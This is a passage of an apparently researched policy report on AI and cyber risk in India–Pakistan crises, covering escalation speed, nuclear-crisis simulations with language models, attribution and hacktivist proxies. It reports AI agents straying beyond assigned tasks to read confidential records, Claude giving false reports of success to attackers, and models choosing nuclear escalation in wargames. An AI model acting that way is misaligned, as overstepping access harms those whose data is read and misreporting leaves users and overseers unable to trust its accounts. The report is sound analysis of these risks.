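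It is hard to say whether losing radar would have changed what Pakistan did on 10 May. Its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told Reuters that the strike on Nur Khan had left it "no option but to retaliate", so it would probably have retaliated anyway, though perhaps on a different scale. Nur Khan is just over a mile from the headquarters that plans Pakistan's nuclear operations, and Clary told Reuters that the strike may have seemed more dangerous than India intended. If Pakistan's generals had lost their radar picture an hour earlier, they would have had more reason to see it that way.

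### Does haste cause escalation?

People generally agree that haste causes mistakes, but there is less evidence that it makes crises escalate. Chernavskikh and Palayer cite Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who chose not to report what turned out to be a false nuclear alarm. His case, usually told as a lesson about human judgment under pressure, is better evidence for the value of doubt than of time, since he judged the alarm correctly without having much time.

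The Pakistani spokesman's claim at 1:45 a.m. on 10 May may have been a hurried mistake. Clary found no sign that the six missiles existed. He suggests that Pakistan may have wanted a pretext for its own missile attack, or may have misread signs that a real Indian attack was coming.

Other escalations that week were not rushed. Clary thinks the crisis could have ended on 7 May, after India had hit its targets and Pakistan had apparently shot down several Indian aircraft. Pakistan's leaders had most of a day to consider that outcome and seem to have decided it was not enough to deter India. Some members of the Pakistani elite complained in private the next day that the government had waited too long, and that hitting back sooner would have prevented further Indian attacks. More time lets leaders plan a larger attack as well as correct errors.

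### Letting software choose the response

A government that fears responding too slowly could let software respond for it. The danger depends on what the software is allowed to do. A program that blocks suspicious traffic or disconnects an infected computer acts only on its owner's network. It gives leaders more time because fewer intrusions require their decision.

Automated retaliation removes the pause between cyber attacks. Suppose two rivals each answer an attack with one that is 10% more disruptive. If officials approve every reply and need six hours each time, 14 replies fit into 88 hours, and the last is about four times as disruptive as the original attack. If software replies once a minute, the sixtieth reply comes within an hour and is about 300 times as disruptive. Real attackers would run out of access to their targets long before that. If each reply were instead 90% as disruptive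 as the attack it answered, the exchange would die out just as quickly. The rule for replying therefore matters as much as the speed, but each state knows only its own rule.

Decision-support systems fall between those cases. They summarise data, predict what an enemy will do or recommend a response, but a person makes the choice. Chernavskikh and Palayer worry about automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without checking it. A hurried officer is especially prone to it because checking takes time. Chernavskikh and Palayer also distinguish puzzles, such as where a missile will land, from mysteries, such as whether an enemy government intends to stop. Software is good at puzzles, but leaders in a crisis mostly need help with mysteries.

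*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including India and Pakistan, have promised in some form to keep humans in control of nuclear use. Kimball argues, however, that nobody has agreed on what a "human in the loop" means or how to verify it. He wants the major nuclear powers to make a binding commitment and to discuss automated "firebreaks", technical limits that would stop command systems from taking AI-enabled steps towards nuclear escalation.

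Neither idea would obviously cover cyber tools used by conventional forces. A state could keep its promise about nuclear launches and still let software shut down a rival's radar network in response to an intrusion. Chernavskikh and Palayer suggest requiring several people to approve critical steps before any nuclear use. This would deliberately slow a response, and some states would find it harder to adopt than others. They write that the leaders of France, Russia and the United States can each order a nuclear strike alone, whereas China may require a collective decision.

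### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Two studies from 2026 tested how language models behave when they have to choose a response. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the Cold War. The models played 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each model played each of the others six times and itself once.

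Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. The models picked from 30 descriptions of actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each action a score that the models could not see: 125 for nuclear threats and alerts, 450 for using tactical (shorter-range, battlefield) nuclear weapons, 850 for threatening a strategic strike, and 1,000 for full nuclear war. Nuclear-level actions also had a 5 to 15% chance of accidentally becoming more extreme, and the opponent could not tell when this had happened.

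Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns. In the other twelve, the scenario set a deadline.

| Model | Wins–losses, open-ended | Wins–losses, with deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 79% |

GPT-5.2 changed the most between open-ended games and games with a deadline. The median of its highest score in each game rose from 175 to 900, and the share of games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons rose from 17% to 100%. Full nuclear war occurred three times, always in a game with a deadline. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose 725 and 950, and accidents raised those choices to full nuclear war. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent backed down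 only 25% of the time.

Payne's result is weaker evidence that time pressure causes escalation than it may seem, because his deadlines did not reduce the models' opportunity to think on each turn. They set a known date when the game would end and whoever was behind would lose. A player who is losing on the final turn has little reason to hold back, because nobody has to live with the consequences. Payne also concedes that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios they came with.

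The rules also encouraged escalation. The side that took the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to how much more forceful it was, and a side with enough territory won the game. Nuclear weapons destroyed forces on both sides, but the rules did not require the winner's country to survive.

Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios instead of using a game. The scenarios put real states in the decision-maker's role, and 76 of them were about escalation. Eight models answered each version of each question five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models could choose no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force.

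The models chose a nuclear option in 8% (ERNIE, from China's Baidu) to 23% (GLM, also Chinese) of their answers. Nearly all of these were threats, and no model chose nuclear use in 2% or more of its answers. The average rate of nuclear options was 31.1% when North Korea was deciding, 19.9% for Pakistan and about 10% for the United States. India's rate was also among the lowest. Jensen and colleagues caution that some of these differences may be appropriate, since Pakistan does threaten early nuclear use. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised the rate significantly for three models, by four to eight percentage points.

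Payne's models used nuclear weapons in 95% of games, while the benchmark's models did so in fewer than 2% of answers. Repetition explains part of the gap, since an average game contained about 31 decisions, and a 2% chance at each would produce at least one nuclear use in about 47% of games. The rest probably comes from the rules, the presence of an opponent and the choice of models.

Neither study shows what a government would do. Real leaders have advisers, allies, voters and families, and they can ask for more information or call the enemy, which the benchmark's five options did not allow. Neither study gave people the same test. In a separate US–China wargame without nuclear options, which Jensen and colleagues cite, language models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. Newer models have since replaced the ones in both studies.

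The results are more useful as a warning about AI advisers. In the benchmark, a model asked the same escalation question five times gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. For 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others. An officer with ten minutes to decide may ask only once and miss this inconsistency, which an analyst with more time could notice by repeating the question.

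## Knowing who is responsible for an attack

After finding out what failed, the victim of an attack still has to identify the attacker. A government that gets this wrong may retaliate against an innocent country, and one that cannot attribute attacks at all gives rivals little reason to fear retaliation. Attribution was already difficult before AI agents. Agents make the attacker's skill, a traditional clue, less useful, and investigators also have to consider the possibility that nobody ordered the intrusion, which they rarely had to do before.

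### From the machine to the state

Herbert Lin's Hoover Institution essay *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* distinguishes between identifying the computers an attack came through, the person who launched it, and the state or organisation ultimately responsible. Server logs can identify a machine, and habits such as working hours can help identify a person. Establishing a state's role usually takes spies, intercepted messages and some understanding of its motives. A background paper by Kuehn, Decker and Rauhut for the think tank ORF America adds a final step, in which a government decides whether to name the culprit.

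In Lin's invented example, someone attacks a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco through a computer in Arkansas that belongs to Karen, who is 84. The attacker, George, is a Chinese citizen in Greece who belongs to a Russian crime group. The group's boss is a close friend of an officer in the FSB, Russia's security service. Two weeks earlier, the officer had complained to the boss over dinner about something going on at the San Francisco site, without mentioning computers. An engineer who only wants to stop the attack can block Karen's machine, but a prosecutor has to find George. A president considering sanctions against Russia has to decide what the officer meant by complaining, which can't be learned from George's computer.

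Kuehn and colleagues think that most of today's uncertainty about who is responsible for an attack concerns the hackers' link to a government rather than the technical evidence. If so, AI tools that help hackers hide that evidence may matter less than people expect. But investigators have often treated an attacker's skill as a sign that a state was involved, so AI that makes attackers more skilled can affect that judgment too.

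Governments that are fairly sure who carried out an attack often do not accuse anyone publicly. An accusation may reveal how they got their evidence, they may prefer to respond secretly, or they may want to avoid a public quarrel. Kuehn and colleagues also see little evidence that naming the main offenders changes their behaviour.

Investigators also have to establish that there was an attack, because computers can fail by accident. Lin considers distinguishing accidents from deliberate acts part of attribution.

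### A Russian group on Pakistani servers

Turla is a Russian hacking group that the US government ties to the FSB. Microsoft's *Frequent freeloader part I* (2024) and Black Lotus Labs' *Snowblind* (2024) describe how Turla worked through a Pakistan-based group. That group overlaps with SideCopy and with APT36, which spied on Indian officials in May 2025. Black Lotus Labs belongs to Lumen, an American telecoms company that can monitor traffic on its own network.

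From late 2022, Turla got into 33 of the servers that the Pakistani hackers used to control their victims' computers. In April 2023 it reached the hackers' own workstations, where it could have taken their passwords, their tools and the files they had stolen. Microsoft believes that Turla has used the tools or servers of at least six other groups over seven years, always for spying.

Turla behaved differently in the two countries where the Pakistani hackers were most active. In Afghanistan it used their access to install its own software on government networks, including those of the foreign ministry and the intelligence directorate. In India it mostly took files that the Pakistani hackers had already stolen from military and defence institutions. Microsoft only once saw Turla use their access to install its own software on an Indian target's computer. Microsoft suggests that Russian leaders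 may have been politically cautious about India, that different parts of the FSB may cover the two countries, or that Microsoft may have missed some of the activity.

An Indian investigator who traced the attacks on most of these victims would have correctly identified a Pakistani group as the intruder, but would have been wrong to assume that only Pakistan had the files. Pytlak treats the case as one in which blame shifted to Pakistan, which fits the one Indian computer with Russian software on it better than it fits the other victims. If that software had wiped the disk instead of spying, the evidence would have pointed to Pakistan. Turla may have wanted Pakistan to be blamed, since Microsoft noticed that some of Turla's files had names similar to the Pakistani group's.

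Two large companies that can see an unusually large share of internet traffic uncovered all this and published their findings about two years after Turla first got in, whereas the fighting in May 2025 lasted four days.

### Malware at a nuclear plant

On 3 September 2019, Pukhraj Singh, a former analyst at India's signals-intelligence agency, warned the government that hackers had got into networks at the Kudankulam nuclear power plant in Tamil Nadu. *Cyberattack Hits Indian Nuclear Plant* (Robbins, 2019) reports that Singh was passing on a tip from a third party and that his warning also covered India's space agency. CERT-In, India's computer emergency response team, knew by the next day.

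The public heard about the malware at the plant on Twitter in late October. The plant's information officer replied that a cyberattack on the control system was "not possible". The Week's *Braving the breach* (2019) points out that this neither confirmed nor denied that there was malware at the plant. On 30 October the state company that operates the plant confirmed that there was.

Officials and Singh disagreed about how far the hackers had got. The atomic energy department found one infected computer, on an administrative network that the operator said was completely separate from the systems controlling the two reactors. Singh had written that "extremely mission-critical targets were hit".

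India never publicly accused anyone of being behind the malware found at its Kudankulam nuclear plant. Computing's *North Korean malware detected in India's Kudankulam nuclear facility* (2019) reports that people believed a North Korean group was responsible. According to Pytlak, technical evidence from security firms pointed to Lazarus, a North Korean state group, but some analysts suspected Pakistan.

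The intrusion came about six months after India and Pakistan had bombed each other's territory, so it was natural to suspect Pakistan, though the suspicion was probably wrong. The suspicion did no visible harm, partly because the government had eight weeks between learning of the malware and having to discuss it. Shashi Tharoor, an opposition politician, was already asking what it would mean if a "hostile power" could attack India's nuclear facilities. If the news had broken on 4 September, ministers would have faced that question before the investigators had an answer.

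### A blackout with two explanations

On 12 October 2020, a few months after Indian and Chinese soldiers had killed each other on the border, Mumbai lost power. According to *China denies report that its hackers caused huge power outage across Mumbai* (Sharma, 2021), the outage affected more than 20 million people, stranded trains and left hospitals running ventilators on generators.

In February 2021, the American security company Recorded Future reported that a group it called RedEcho, which it linked to China, had targeted ten organisations in India's power sector. They included four of the five regional centres that balance supply and demand on the grid. Its report, *China-Linked Group RedEcho Targets the Indian Power Sector Amid Heightened Border Tensions* (2021), argues that such organisations hold little worth stealing, so the hackers were probably gaining access for later use. The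 company did not have enough evidence to match RedEcho to any known Chinese group, and at least five of those groups used one of the programs it found.

Recorded Future called the alleged link between malware and the Mumbai blackout "unsubstantiated", but Sharma wrote in The Independent that, according to the company's study, a Chinese cyberattack may have caused the blackout.

Indian ministers then contradicted one another. Nitin Raut, energy minister of Maharashtra, the state that includes Mumbai, said there had definitely been a cyberattack and that it was sabotage. The state's home minister cited a preliminary police report that also alleged sabotage, according to Firstpost's *How China-linked group RedEcho is targeting India's power grid* (2021). But Deccan Herald's *Mumbai power outage due to human error not cyber attack* (2021) quotes the federal power minister, R. K. Singh, as saying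 that two teams had investigated and blamed human error. He said one team had found cyberattacks, but they were unrelated to the blackout. China said the allegations were fabricated.

Each explanation suited the people who offered it. Parties opposed to the federal government ran Maharashtra, and sabotage would have excused the state's own grid managers. The federal government, which blamed human error, was in the middle of a mutual troop withdrawal from the border, and both armies had just pulled back from a disputed lake. Human error is still the more credible explanation, because Recorded Future declined to blame the blackout on the hackers it had discovered, even though doing so would have brought it a great deal of attention.

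The doubt may also have helped keep the peace. India's government could treat the blackout as an accident and carry on with the withdrawal, which would have been harder if everyone had agreed that China caused it. Uncertain attribution is most dangerous when officials are confident and wrong, and no government acted on a wrong answer in any of these three cases.

### When skill stops being a clue

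For decades, researchers took a sophisticated intrusion as a sign of state hackers and a crude one as a sign of amateurs or petty criminals, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026). They reasoned that only a state would pay a large team of specialists for months. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) concludes that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation".

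Anthropic based this on misuse of its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026. One case was a spying campaign, which Anthropic linked to Russia, against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Criminals connected to the ShinyHunters gang took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A lone hacktivist ran a campaign against European political parties. Two Chinese undergraduates used Claude to search for unknown software flaws and found more than a dozen possible ones in a month. Anthropic thinks that campaigns like the first three would have needed many skilled people a year earlier.

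These cases do not show how common such campaigns are, because Anthropic chose its most notable ones. The company could also say something about who was behind several of them. It linked the spying campaign to Russia partly because an operator spoke Russian and because the targets, including Ukrainian officials and drone makers, would interest Russia. Using AI agents does not hide a motive like that, but it may hide other evidence. Investigators often recognise a group by the malware it reuses, and the agents in the spying campaign rebuilt its malware whenever a security product detected it.

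AI could make an attack's skill weaker evidence that a state was responsible. Suppose an investigator initially thinks it equally likely that a state or someone else carried out an attack, then learns that it was highly skilled. If 60% of state attacks and 10% of other attacks were this skilled before AI agents, such skill was six times as common in state attacks, and the evidence raises the probability that a state was responsible from 50% to 86%. If AI raises the share of other attacks that are this skilled to 50%, the ratio falls to 1.2, and the same evidence raises the probability only to 55%.

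| Chance that a state is responsible, starting from 50% | After a skilled attack | After a crude attack |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI agents | 86% | 31% |
| With AI agents | 55% | 44% |

The percentages are invented, but they illustrate two effects. A skilled attack becomes weaker evidence of who carried it out, and a crude attack weaker evidence that a state was not involved.

Other evidence can make up for much of this. Suppose the choice of target and some intercepted messages are together 15 times as likely if a state is responsible as if one is not, and are independent of the attacker's skill. The investigator then becomes 99% confident that a state is responsible if skill is as strong a clue as it used to be, and 95% confident if it is weaker. Skill matters most as a clue in the first hours, when investigators have little other evidence.

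The difference between the old clue and the new one matters least to an official who is already confident that the rival was responsible. An official who starts out 90% sure ends up 98% sure with the old clue and 92% sure with the new one. In a crisis, that initial confidence may be a greater danger than the weaker clue.

### Intrusions that nobody ordered

In October 2026, CERT-In reported that AI developers' agents had entered Indian systems. The agents had gone beyond their assigned tasks and read business records, including personal data and confidential material. No victim noticed, and the developers discovered the intrusions only through internal reviews.

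These intrusions do not fit Lin's scheme well. Investigators could in principle trace the machines, and the operators would be the researchers who started the test. But those researchers did not choose the target, and no state or organisation wanted the records. Lin separates accidents from deliberate acts, and these intrusions had features of both, because the software took a series of purposeful steps that no person had intended. CERT-In also found that agents in separate operations had used the same way in, which an investigator could mistake for a single determined intruder who kept coming back.

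### What an Indian official would have inferred in May 2025

There is no report of such an intrusion during the fighting of May 2025, when AI agents were much less capable. If one had occurred, the victim most likely would not have noticed it, so officials would have inferred nothing.

Suppose, though, that CERT-In's analysts were searching hard for Pakistani hackers that week and found the intrusion. They would see that someone had quietly read confidential files without demanding money or boasting online. Criminals usually want payment, and the hacktivists of May 2025 announced nearly everything they did. Spies keep quiet, and APT36 was spying on Indian officials at the time. To use invented figures, an official weighing these possibilities might have assumed that spies stay silent 90% of the time and that criminals and hacktivists do so 10% of the time.

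| Explanation | Before seeing the silence | After | After, if stray agents are on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan-linked group | 50% | 78% | 65% |
| Another state | 10% | 16% | 13% |
| Criminals | 30% | 5% | 4% |
| Hacktivists | 10% | 2% | 1% |
| An AI agent that strayed | not considered | not considered | 16% |

In the last column, the official gives stray agents a 10% chance at the start, scales down the other explanations to make room and assumes that a stray agent always stays silent. Suspicion of Pakistan falls from 78% to 65%, a modest change that might still make someone ask for another day of investigation. In 2025 almost no official would have included a row for stray agents, and an explanation that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the evidence shows.

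A mistake about who was responsible would probably not have mattered much if the agent had only read business records. India had put up with APT36's spying for twelve years without using force, and one more suspected case would have received little attention. A mistake could have mattered more if the victim had been a power company, where the same access might have allowed sabotage. The analysts might have found the intrusion on 10 May, when Pakistani media were reporting that hackers had shut down most of India's grid.

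A developer could have cleared up the mistake, but only after noticing it, and the fighting lasted about 88 hours. Officials would also have had to believe the developer. An American company that admits to breaking into Indian systems has little reason to lie, because the admission harms it. Indian officials might be slower to accept the same explanation from a company in China, which is Pakistan's main arms supplier. Chinese developers have also had trouble with their agents. A headline beside The Express Tribune's *AI agents accessed Indian computer systems without authorisation* (2026) reported that Tencent had said its agents showed unintended browsing behaviour.

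Real cases of stray AI agents also give guilty states an excuse. A government whose hackers are caught reading a rival's files can now suggest that a company's AI test went wrong, and the victim will know that such accidents happen.

### Evidence beyond the victim's network

Attackers can fake or remove some of the traces they leave on a victim's network, but a government can also put monitoring software in a rival's networks in advance and see attacks being launched from them. According to Lin, this reportedly helped the United States identify North Korea as the attacker of Sony Pictures in 2014. AI agents do little to defeat this method, because it does not depend on how skilled the attack looks. However, a state has to break into a rival's networks to monitor them, and in a crisis a rival that finds the software may mistake it for pre-positioning.

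Secret sources may identify an attacker well enough to preserve deterrence. But in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025), Generous, Cook and Pruet of Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, warn that AI could make confident attribution impossible, and that an aggressor who does not expect to get caught has no reason to hold back. They contrast cyberattacks, which are hard to trace, with nuclear missiles, whose launches satellites can see. They give no example of AI having made an attack impossible to attribute.

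Lin would reply that attackers cannot be sure of staying hidden either. An attacker who would gain 10 units from an attack and lose 100 from retaliation should hold back if there is more than a 10% chance that the victim will identify it and retaliate. Attribution that often fails can therefore still deter attacks, provided that it sometimes succeeds and the victim is willing to act on it. Retaliation needs much better evidence than deterrence does, and Generous and colleagues' worry applies more to a victim that has to choose a target.

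AI can also help investigators. Lin notes that tracing an attack through a network means searching large volumes of mostly irrelevant records, a task that suits AI. In 2016 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, asked for tools that would recognise individual hackers by their behaviour, even when they changed computers. AI agents make this harder, because a hacker who leaves most of the work to an agent leaves little behaviour of their own to recognise. In the GTG-1002 campaign, which Anthropic exposed in 2025, Claude did most of the hands-on work.

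Investigators also need records to search. After the October cases, CERT-In advised organisations to keep security logs for at least 180 days, The Express Tribune reported. In August 2024, Microsoft saw Turla use access that the Pakistani group had gained in a break-in that March. A victim that kept only three months of logs would have lost the record of the original break-in, and with it the best evidence that there were two intruders.

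The third source is new. Unlike a victim, a company that runs an AI model on its own servers can see what a hacker asks the model to do, when, and from which account. Anthropic's investigators could see the Russian-speaking operator's nickname, the organisations the campaign had already attacked, and those it was planning to target.

Such logs can still mislead. One criminal linked to ShinyHunters spent about three weeks attacking other organisations with an access key stolen from a victim, so the account holder in the records was innocent. CyberScoop reported that Anthropic also accuses two Chinese companies, Moonshot and DeepSeek, of secretly passing their customers' requests to Claude. In that arrangement, Anthropic's customer is the Chinese company, not the actual user. One of those users was probably connected to the Chinese military.

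Developers of open-weight models have no such logs, so a state that wants to hide will probably use one of these models and accept a somewhat weaker tool. Company logs will then be most useful for identifying criminals and careless hackers, and for explaining incidents caused by stray agents from the large developers. Access to the logs will also be uneven, because American companies hold most of them for the strongest models and India has better relations with the United States than some of its rivals do. If the Pakistani or Chinese government were accused on the basis of an American company's private records, it could reasonably ask to see them.

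### Standards for accusations

Pytlak recommends that India and Pakistan each publish a policy on attribution, which neither has done. Kuehn and colleagues also want governments to say how confident they are in every accusation, as some already do. In 2015, members of a United Nations expert group agreed on a nonbinding norm that acknowledges how hard attribution is and how much a cyber incident could endanger peace.

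A published standard for attributing cyberattacks would not persuade the accused country. China answered one accusation by saying that the technical details were not a complete chain of evidence, and it would probably say the same about better evidence. The standard would be more useful at home. If India's policy required one agency to finish its checks before any minister named a country, a prime minister under pressure would have a reason to wait that did not look like weakness. The policy could also list explanations that investigators must consider, such as a third state working through someone else's servers or an AI agent being tested. Adding this list would take little effort and would help officials avoid missing these possibilities.

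A federal policy might not have stopped Raut, a state minister, from alleging that sabotage caused the Mumbai blackout. A standard could also backfire. If a government announces that it needs "high confidence" to retaliate and then declares high confidence, the public will expect retaliation. It would be safer to publish rules for making accusations and leave the response open.

### Hotlines

Pytlak proposes a hotline for cyber incidents, with a directory of contacts and some technical cooperation. It would be separate from the existing military hotline, which connects the officers in charge of operations in the two armies.

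A denial over the hotline is weak evidence, because guilty and innocent governments will both deny an attack. If guilty governments deny it 95% of the time and innocent ones 99%, a denial should lower a 50% suspicion only to 49%. The response to a request for action is more informative. For example, India could give Pakistan the address of a server on Pakistani territory and ask for it to be taken offline within the hour. Agreeing would end a guilty government's access but do little harm to an innocent one. Pakistan could also show that the same intruder had broken into its own systems, which would be good evidence of a stray agent or a third party.

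A hotline helps only if governments use it. In March 2022, Pakistan complained that India had not used their existing hotline to warn it about a missile India had launched by mistake. The cause of that accident was known, and the missile was clearly India's. Officials who suspect a cyber intrusion have less incentive to call, because describing what they have found would reveal to the other side how good their defences are. A cyber hotline would probably work best for incidents that embarrass neither government, and stray AI agents are the clearest example.

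If an AI agent breaks into an Indian network during a test, the most valuable call would come from its developer. CERT-In, India's computer emergency response team, has asked developers to keep their tests in simulated environments, restrict agents' access to the internet and report unauthorised activity at once. A report within hours could end a false suspicion before officials act on it, but a report made after a long internal review would come too late. A developer that calls CERT-In during a crisis should probably also call the Pakistani authorities, since Pakistan is the country India is most likely to suspect.

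## Hacktivists and other proxies

Investigators who identify the hackers behind an attack still have to work out how much a government was involved. The hackers may be soldiers, contractors, student activists, or people the government has never heard of. Their ties to a state can be as unclear as those of the militants in Kashmir, and AI agents could make some of these hackers much more dangerous.

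### From tolerating hackers to commanding them

Healey (2012), in *Beyond Attribution*, argued that knowing who is to blame for an attack may matter more to policymakers than knowing who carried it out. He proposed a ten-level spectrum of state responsibility, ranging from a government that helps stop the attack to one that integrates outside hackers into its own forces.

Maurer (2018), in *Cyber Proxies and Their Implications for Liberal Democracies*, writes that a state can delegate work to hackers, orchestrate them or passively support them. He gives examples in a book reviewed in *States and Their Proxies in Cyber Operations* (Weber, 2018). The United States delegates to contractors and controls them closely. Iran has orchestrated students who had previously acted on their own, funding and coordinating them. Russia mostly leaves its criminals alone as long as they attack foreigners. Maurer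 calls this passive support "sanctioning", meaning that the state permits the hacking.

| Healey's level | What the government does | Nearest term in Maurer | Legally responsible for the attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Helps to stop the attack | None | No |
| Prohibited but inadequate | Tries to stop it and fails | None | No |
| Ignored | Knows about it and does nothing | Sanctioning | No |
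| Encouraged | Urges hackers on as a matter of policy | Sanctioning or orchestration | No |
| Shaped | Gives some support | Orchestration | Not for money, tools or general support alone |
| Coordinated | Suggests details such as targets or timing | Orchestration | Only if it directs or controls the operation |
| Ordered | Tells hackers to carry out the attack | Delegation | Yes |
| Rogue-conducted | Loses control of its own staff, who attack without permission | None | Yes, if they act in an official capacity |
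| Executed | Attacks with its own forces | None | Yes |
| Integrated | Attacks with its own forces and proxies together | Delegation | Yes |

Healey's levels correspond approximately to Maurer's terms. The last column applies the rules in *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025), a report by Chinese and European lawyers.

The hacktivists of May 2025, many of whom lived in third countries such as Bangladesh, probably belong near "ignored" or "encouraged". APT36 and SideWinder probably belong several rows further down, but nobody has shown publicly who gives their orders. A state can also change its approach. In Maurer's account, China first tolerated patriotic hackers, then backed them, and then brought them under firm control after Xi Jinping took power.

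### When a state is legally responsible

Chen and colleagues explain that under international law, a state is responsible for what its soldiers and spies do in their official roles, even when they disobey orders. It is responsible for what private hackers do only in narrower circumstances, chiefly if it instructed, directed or controlled them. Most lawyers define control by a test that the International Court of Justice set out in 1986, in a case about American support for rebels in Nicaragua. Under that test, the state must have "effective control" of the particular operation from beginning to end, including the power to make it fail.

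A minority of lawyers prefer "overall control", a test from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A state meets this test if it supports an organised armed group, for example with money or training, and helps plan what the group does. Loose hacker collectives may not be organised enough for the test to apply.

Suppose an intelligence officer gives a hacktivist group an AI agent and pays for its computing, and the group attacks a hospital in a rival country. The officer's state is legally responsible if the officer told the group to attack that hospital. It is not responsible for the attack if the officer only provided the money and the tool, or if the officer named a ministry's website as the target and the group added the hospital on its own. The sponsor therefore has a legal defence when its proxy goes too far, which is also when the victim is angriest.

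Legal responsibility matters because a victim state needs it to justify countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts taken in response to another state's wrongdoing. But governments in a crisis may act before the legal question is settled. India, for example, did not have to satisfy a court before it struck Pakistan in May 2025.

A weaker rule covers states that merely tolerate attacks from their territory. Since 2015 UN members have endorsed 11 voluntary norms, including one that states "should not knowingly allow their territory to be used" for internationally wrongful cyber acts. A UN expert group said in 2021 that a state which learns of such an attack should take reasonable steps to end it, but is not expected to monitor every network. The group added that a state is not responsible for an attack merely because it came from that state's territory.

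Healey would go further and hold nations responsible for major attacks that their citizens conduct or that start on their soil. This would make it harder for governments to hide behind patriotic volunteers. Between India and Pakistan, it would also encourage hasty accusations, since one person in Lahore or Pune with a downloaded AI model could make their country responsible for a major attack.

### Why AI might make proxies more dangerous

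The argument for worrying about proxies combines three claims. AI makes proxies more capable. Sponsors are willing to use them because they can still deny involvement. Sponsors also have less control over proxies than over their own forces, so proxies may attack targets that their sponsors would have avoided.

The danger depends on how capable the hackers are, how firmly their sponsor controls them, and whether the sponsor expects to take the blame. Capable hackers under firm control are in effect another branch of the armed forces. Uncontrolled hackers with little ability mostly deface websites. A sponsor that expects to be blamed has a strong reason to hold its hackers back.

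### What the misuse data show

Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), the largest public study of AI misuse by hackers, examined 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It scored each account's risk from 0 to 100 by adding up measures of the threat the person posed, how much Claude contributed, and the actual or potential harm. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

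People with little skill could also get a lot of help. A person's technical ability correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of their risk score. In the second half of the year, more people of low and moderate skill used Claude during live intrusions as well as to prepare for them.

These numbers are weaker evidence about proxies than they appear. The results cover all the accounts together, with no separate figure for hacktivists. Guru and colleagues selected accounts whose activity they knew in enough detail, and acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The score measures how worrying an account's activity was, not whether an attack would succeed.

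Most of the misuse was preparation. About 69% of the accounts used Claude to develop tools, mainly malware. Only 54 of the 832 accounts (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, or getting from one computer in a network to others, which an intruder usually has to do to reach anything well guarded. Those 54 had a higher average score than the accounts overall (56.4 against 46.8), so the most worrying behaviour was still uncommon.

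### One hacktivist with AI agents

A case in Anthropic's September 2026 report is better evidence of what one volunteer can do. In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist used Claude against European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers. The month-long campaign used stolen AI access keys, so other people paid for the computing and the hacktivist's activity blended in with theirs.

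The hacktivist got inside at least 14 of 42 targets. Claude helped build an exploit for an undocumented flaw in common website software, and it worked on at least four sites. The hacktivist took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions from one campaign-management service, then combined stolen files with older leaks in a search engine that let anyone look up, by name, people linked to the targeted movement.

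One person did this, and it caused far more harm than the confirmed website defacements of May 2025. A similar search engine for the home addresses of Indian or Pakistani soldiers, published during a crisis, could cause real fear even if no one broke into a military network.

The targets were still fairly easy. Political parties and think tanks hold sensitive data, but they are seldom as well defended as an air force, and the campaign doesn't show whether the same person could have disabled a radar. In the other cases in Anthropic's report, the nearest thing to control of physical equipment was a claim by criminals who had broken into an energy company. They said they could adjust the current of electric-car chargers in customers' homes.

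An AI agent can supply much of the skill for an attack but not the access. Volunteers who join after a crisis begins seldom have the insider or the months of preparation that breaking into a military network may require, so they are more likely to attack whatever systems are exposed.

Self-spreading attacks are an exception. Maurer warned in a 2018 article for Good Authority, a political-science site, that less skilled hackers can be more dangerous than skilled ones because they can't write code precise enough to limit the damage. His example was WannaCry, malware that spread around the world in 2017 and forced British hospitals to turn patients away. An AI agent might write more careful code, but a novice could not judge whether it had.

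Hacktivists also exaggerate, as they did throughout May 2025, so their announcements are poor evidence of growing ability. AI could lead them to make false claims by mistake as well. A volunteer who trusted an agent's false report of success, like those Claude gave GTG-1002, might announce the shutdown of a power station that was running normally.

### Why sponsors use proxies, and who believes their denials

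Mannan (2020), in *Projecting Power*, writes that states may use proxies to escape international law, hide their role, or fight when the public does not want a conventional war. *Honing Cyber Attribution*, an article in a Columbia University journal, notes that people normally delegate work to specialists, so if state agencies are the better hackers, states must have some other reason to delegate.

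AI agents can do work for which a state might once have recruited outsiders. If a few officers can supervise agents doing the work of fifty hackers, a government short of staff has less need of volunteers. Governments that mainly want to hide their role would still want volunteers.

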